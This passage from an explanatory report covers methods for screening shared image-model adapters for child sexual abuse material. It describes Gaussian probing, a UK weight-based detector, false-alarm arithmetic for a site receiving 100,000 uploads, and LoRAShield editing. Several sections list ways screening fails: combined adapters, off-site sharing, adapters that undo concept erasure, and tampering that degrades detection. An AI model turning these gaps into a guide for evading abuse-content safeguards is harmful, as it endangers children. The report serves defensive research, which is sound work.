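Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, blames much of the confusion on the reporting form, which had a single "Generative AI" checkbox that companies ticked for very different reasons. Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, and said none of its reports concerned AI-generated material.

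A better figure for 2025 is about 182,000 reports of people possessing, generating or trying to generate such material with AI. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* divides these into about 145,000 reports of people using AI on an existing abusive file without a text prompt, 30,000 of people uploading a file and adding a prompt, and 7,000 of people generating or possessing AI-made material. Another 133,000 reports mentioned AI without enough detail to classify them.

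Even 182,000 is hard to compare with the previous year's 67,000, which may include some of the 30,759 reports that Amazon's AI division filed in 2024. NCMEC also has no category for adapters, so its reports can't show how many harmful ones exist.

### Gaussian probing

Vinith Suriyakumar, who also led the *Unstable Unlearning* study, worked with colleagues at MIT, Boston University and Thorn on a method called Gaussian probing. They presented it at a workshop of the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. It works in five steps:

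1. The screener attaches the adapter to its base model.
2. The screener feeds in random noise, without a prompt, as if starting to generate a picture.
3. While the model carries out its denoising steps, the program records the signals inside chosen layers.
4. The program averages these signals over all the steps and many samples of noise, which gives one list of numbers for the adapter.
5. A simple classifier, trained on adapters of known content, uses that list to sort the adapter into a category.

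The program never turns the result into a picture. If $H_t(\nu_j)$ stands for the signals at step $t$ when the model starts from noise sample $\nu_j$, the simplest form of the average over $m$ samples and $T$ steps is

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{mT}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H_t(\nu_j)$$

This average reflects how the adapter changes the model's computation, so two adapters that change the model's behaviour in the same way should give similar averages, even if their ranks or training settings differ. For small updates, the shift in the signals is roughly proportional to the update, so a linear classifier can be enough.

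In a controlled test, Suriyakumar and colleagues trained 1,000 adapters on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult sexual content for each of three base models (Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX). They varied the rank and other settings at random so that the category could not be inferred from them. Gaussian probing separated the two categories almost perfectly on all three models, as did a simpler method that compressed each adapter's raw weights and classified the result.

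In the harder version of this test, the classifier was trained without any adapters from one dataset in each category, then tested on adapters made from those datasets. Both methods still did well. Gaussian probing did better than raw weights on SDXL, but worse on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.

Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that raw weights did better on those two models because the classifier was recognizing quirks of the datasets rather than their content. A classifier using raw weights could tell almost any two datasets apart, even two sets of ordinary pictures. One using Gaussian probing could hardly tell sets of ordinary pictures apart on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, although it easily separated ordinary from sexual content. This is good evidence that Gaussian probing mostly measures content. It doesn't fully explain the raw weights' success, though, since the quirks of familiar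 datasets should be little help with an unfamiliar one. Raw weights may contain information about both content and dataset quirks.

A test on about a thousand SDXL adapters from Civitai gives a better reason to distrust raw weights. The adult adapters had a median rank of 64, compared with 32 for the others, and tended to make larger updates. A classifier that used only the size of each layer's update did about as well as one that used the compressed weights.

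The researchers then removed these size differences from the test adapters. They measured the results by AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The AUROC fell from 0.920 to 0.832 for raw weights but rose from 0.924 to 0.943 for Gaussian probing.

### The test on real harmful adapters

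Suriyakumar and colleagues also tested Gaussian probing on adapters that offenders had specialized for CSAM. Authorized organizations kept these files, and the researchers never handled or generated abusive images. The classifier correctly distinguished every one of these adapters from ordinary and adult adapters downloaded from Civitai, but the samples were small.

If the method's true miss rate for harmful adapters is $m$, the chance of catching all $n$ in a test is $(1-m)^n$. The last column shows the $m$ at which that chance falls to 5%, so miss rates up to about that level are still plausible.

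| Base model | Harmful adapters | Missed | Noise samples per adapter | Plausible miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 0 | 512 | up to 15% |
| SDXL | 34 | 0 | 512 | up to 8% |
| FLUX | 74 | 0 | 4 | up to 4% |

The calculation assumes that the adapters are independent of one another. If a few people made most of them, the uncertainty is greater.

The classifier wrongly labelled under 1% of ordinary adapters as CSAM on the two Stable Diffusion models, and 4.21% on FLUX. Computing and security constraints limited the researchers to four noise samples on FLUX, which may explain the higher rate. The classifier also labelled roughly 2% to 4% of adult adapters as CSAM. Some of those labels may have been correct, since nobody knows exactly what the adapters were trained on.

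The harmful adapters came from a different source than the others, which weakens this test. If the two collections differed in some other way, such as the training software, the classifier could have used that difference too. The researchers describe the result as evidence that the groups can be separated in this data and don't claim near-perfect detection in everyday use.

### Reading one direction from the weights

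In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published a method by Africa and colleagues that needs less computation because it uses only the adapter's weights and never runs the image model. The method starts from the largest rank-1 piece of each weight update, $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^T$, where $v_1$ is the input direction the piece responds to and $u_1$ is the direction it adds to the layer's output. It joins the $u_1$ vectors from all the cross-attention layers into one long vector and gives that to a simple classifier. Multiplying an update by a constant changes $\sigma_1$ but not the direction $u_1$, so the size of the update doesn't affect the classifier.

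The output direction is much more useful than the cue. When the researchers used the cue, $v_1$, instead, the AUROC over seven subjects fell to 0.822. This makes sense because two people can choose different trigger words for the same subject, but both their adapters have to push the picture towards that subject.

The researchers trained the classifier only on harmless stand-ins. For apparent age, they made 300 adapters from computer-generated faces of children, youths and adults, and the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.993. On the 957 adapters described earlier, which cover seven subjects, the main AUROC was 0.976. The features predicted the learning rate and training algorithm about as poorly as they predicted the rank, so the method detects an adapter's content rather than its training settings.

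Some of this accuracy may still come from quirks of the datasets. To check, the researchers trained a bird detector on one collection of bird pictures and tested it on another. The AUROC was 0.77 or 0.85, depending on which collection was used for training, compared with 0.957 when the training data included both. A site that receives adapters trained on many kinds of pictures should expect results closer to the lower figures.

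Africa and colleagues also tested adapters whose training affects the images only when the prompt contains a rare word. The classifier still identified the hidden age group with an AUROC of 0.83 overall, 0.96 for children and 0.68 for youths. The score for youths is weak, because chance for AUROC is 0.5. The paper instead compares these results with 0.33, which is the chance level for accuracy among three groups.

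The signal also survived added noise, rescaling and lower numerical precision. The researchers withheld the details of two other kinds of tampering that they found moderately effective.

### How the two methods compare

Gaussian probing takes far more computation than the UK method, which needs only linear algebra on an ordinary processor. With 512 noise samples and 30 steps each, screening one adapter takes roughly as many steps as generating 512 pictures. Civitai's users generated 599.6 million images and videos on the site in 2024. If a typical one took 30 steps, screening every new upload this way would add at most about a quarter to the site's generation work. With only four noise samples, the extra work would be negligible.

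Africa and colleagues ran their method and Gaussian probing on the same harmless adapters. Their method had a higher AUROC on age (0.993 compared with 0.967) and on telling animal genera apart (0.987 compared with 0.860), while Gaussian probing did slightly better over all seven subjects (0.986 compared with 0.976). The comparison may be unfair to Gaussian probing, because they used signals from only one part of the model, and Suriyakumar and colleagues got better results by combining several layers. When Africa and colleagues combined the two methods, the AUROC rose to between 0.993 and 0.995, so each method seems to detect something the other misses.

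The evidence for Gaussian probing is more relevant because it includes real harmful adapters, while the UK method has been shown to work only on stand-ins for such adapters. The UK method detects apparent age, so an adapter for illustrating children's books would also get a high score. A site would need to detect sexual content as well, and no test has shown that the two detectors together would identify CSAM adapters.

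Both methods have further blind spots:

- **Combined adapters.** People often use several adapters at once, and a combination may do something that none of its parts does alone. The 320,300 resources published on Civitai in 2024 could form about 51 billion pairs, so a site can't test them all.
- **Exchange elsewhere.** A site can screen only what people upload to it. When Civitai banned models of real people, users moved more than 5,000 of them to another host, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Offenders also pass files to one another directly. Police could still use either method on files they seize, and the UK method would be easier to run.
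- **Accidental damage.** Both methods try to identify what someone trained an adapter on. An adapter trained on cartoons that happens to undo a model's concept erasure would count as harmless, because its training pictures were harmless.

The last of these matters most for the safety measures in earlier sections. To find accidental damage, a site would have to attach the adapter to a protected model and test what the model can then produce.

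### What a small error rate means for 100,000 uploads

At its 2024 pace, Civitai receives 100,000 uploads in a little under four months. It removes 5 to 10 problematic models a month, or about 20 to 40 per 100,000 uploads. The table shows what would happen if the true number were 30, and if it were 100 because many go unnoticed. It assumes the screen catches every harmful adapter.

| Harmless adapters wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right, with 30 harmful | Share of flags that are right, with 100 harmful |
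|---|---|---|---|
| 4.21% | about 4,200 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 1% | about 1,000 | 2.9% | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 23% | 50% |

At the error rate measured on ordinary FLUX adapters, at least 97 of every 100 flags would be wrong, even though the screen missed no harmful adapters. Harmless adapters are so numerous that even a small percentage of them far outnumbers the harmful ones. Amazon's scan of its training data had the same problem. It wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand of the billions of items it covered, yet 99.6% of its flags were false.

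The UK method may raise fewer false alarms, but the tests so far are too small to tell. Its age detector made no confident mistakes on 627 adapters unrelated to age. Its true error rate could still be nearly 0.5%, or almost 500 false alarms in 100,000 uploads.

A screen with these error rates can still be useful. It would reduce 100,000 files to about 4,300, or fewer than 40 a day, which a small team could review. A second method could shorten the list further. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless adapters and its mistakes were unrelated to the first method's, about 42 false alarms would remain. In practice the mistakes would overlap, and the second method might also clear some harmful adapters.

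Reviewers can't settle a doubtful case by generating an image, so they would have to rely on the description, the uploader's history and any sample pictures. A flag is therefore a good reason to hold a file for review, but not to accuse its uploader. Automatically deleting adapters or reporting people would mostly affect innocent uploaders.

### Editing an adapter before sharing it

Screening doesn't help someone who shares a harmless adapter that other people then misuse. If a man uploads an adapter trained on his own portraits, a stranger can attach it to a model and ask for violent or sexual pictures of him. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) propose in *LoRAShield* that the hosting site edit such an adapter before anyone downloads it.

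The owner first names what the adapter should not produce, such as blood. A language model suggests five related words and five opposites, and the program adjusts the adapter so that a forbidden word has the same effect on the model as its opposite. Let $f$ be the vector for a forbidden word, $g$ the vector for its replacement, $\Delta$ the original update, $\hat\Delta$ the edited one and $s$ the strength at which users attach the adapter. The program minimises

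$$\|(W+s\hat\Delta)f-(W+s\Delta)g\|^2+\eta\,\|\hat\Delta-\Delta\|^2$$

The first term makes the forbidden word behave like its replacement. The second keeps the edited adapter close to the original, and $\eta$ sets the balance. The program also allows for small disturbances to the weights, so that the edit covers words with similar meanings. UCE edits a whole model in a similar way, but LoRAShield changes only the adapter. The site needs neither the owner's pictures nor any harmful ones.

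Chen and colleagues tested two style adapters, one for 3D rendering and one for pixel art, on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two popular variants of it. The table gives NudeNet's nudity scores when the prompts asked for nudity.

| Base model | 3D style, original | 3D style, edited | Pixel art, original | Pixel art, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| DreamShaper | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
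| Realistic Vision | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.09 |

These are large reductions, and some of the remaining detections were false alarms. The evidence that blood was removed is weaker. The researchers tested this on two adapters, one for pictures of cats and one for pictures of Donald Trump, and measured it only by CLIP similarity. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the score fell from 14.1 to 12.6 for cats and to 12.7 for Trump. Without a score for pictures that contain no blood, these scores don't show whether the blood was gone.

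The edited adapters followed harmless prompts about as well as before. Chen and colleagues also report that editing changed the pictures less than choosing a different random starting point did, but by FID, one of their two measures, it changed the cat pictures more on all three base models. The comparison is also lenient, because a new starting point can produce a completely different picture.

Editing each adapter took about 14 seconds and used 0.23 GB of graphics memory. At that speed, one graphics card could process 100,000 adapters in about 16 days.

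Combining adapters did not easily defeat the protection. Chen and colleagues merged the edited 3D adapter with each of five popular adapters, and the nudity score never rose above 0.08. But for three of the five, the score was 0.10 or less even with the unedited 3D adapter, so those three results are weak evidence that the protection survives merging.

The adapter's rank may limit the method. As with UCE, redirecting five words can require a change of rank up to 5. The program then cuts the edited update back to the adapter's original rank by dropping its smallest components. The rank-128 adapter that Chen and colleagues used probably has plenty of unused room for the edit. In a rank-4 adapter, the edit would have to compete for room with the style or face the adapter had learned. Few shared adapters have a rank as high as 128, so the method needs testing at lower ranks.

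LoRAShield protects the person or style in the adapter, but the base model can still produce everything it could before. A user who detaches the adapter removes the protection but also loses the person or style, so the protection is harder to strip out than a model's filter. Copies downloaded before the edit remain unprotected. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the protection survives further fine-tuning, which has undone many of developers' edits to whole models.
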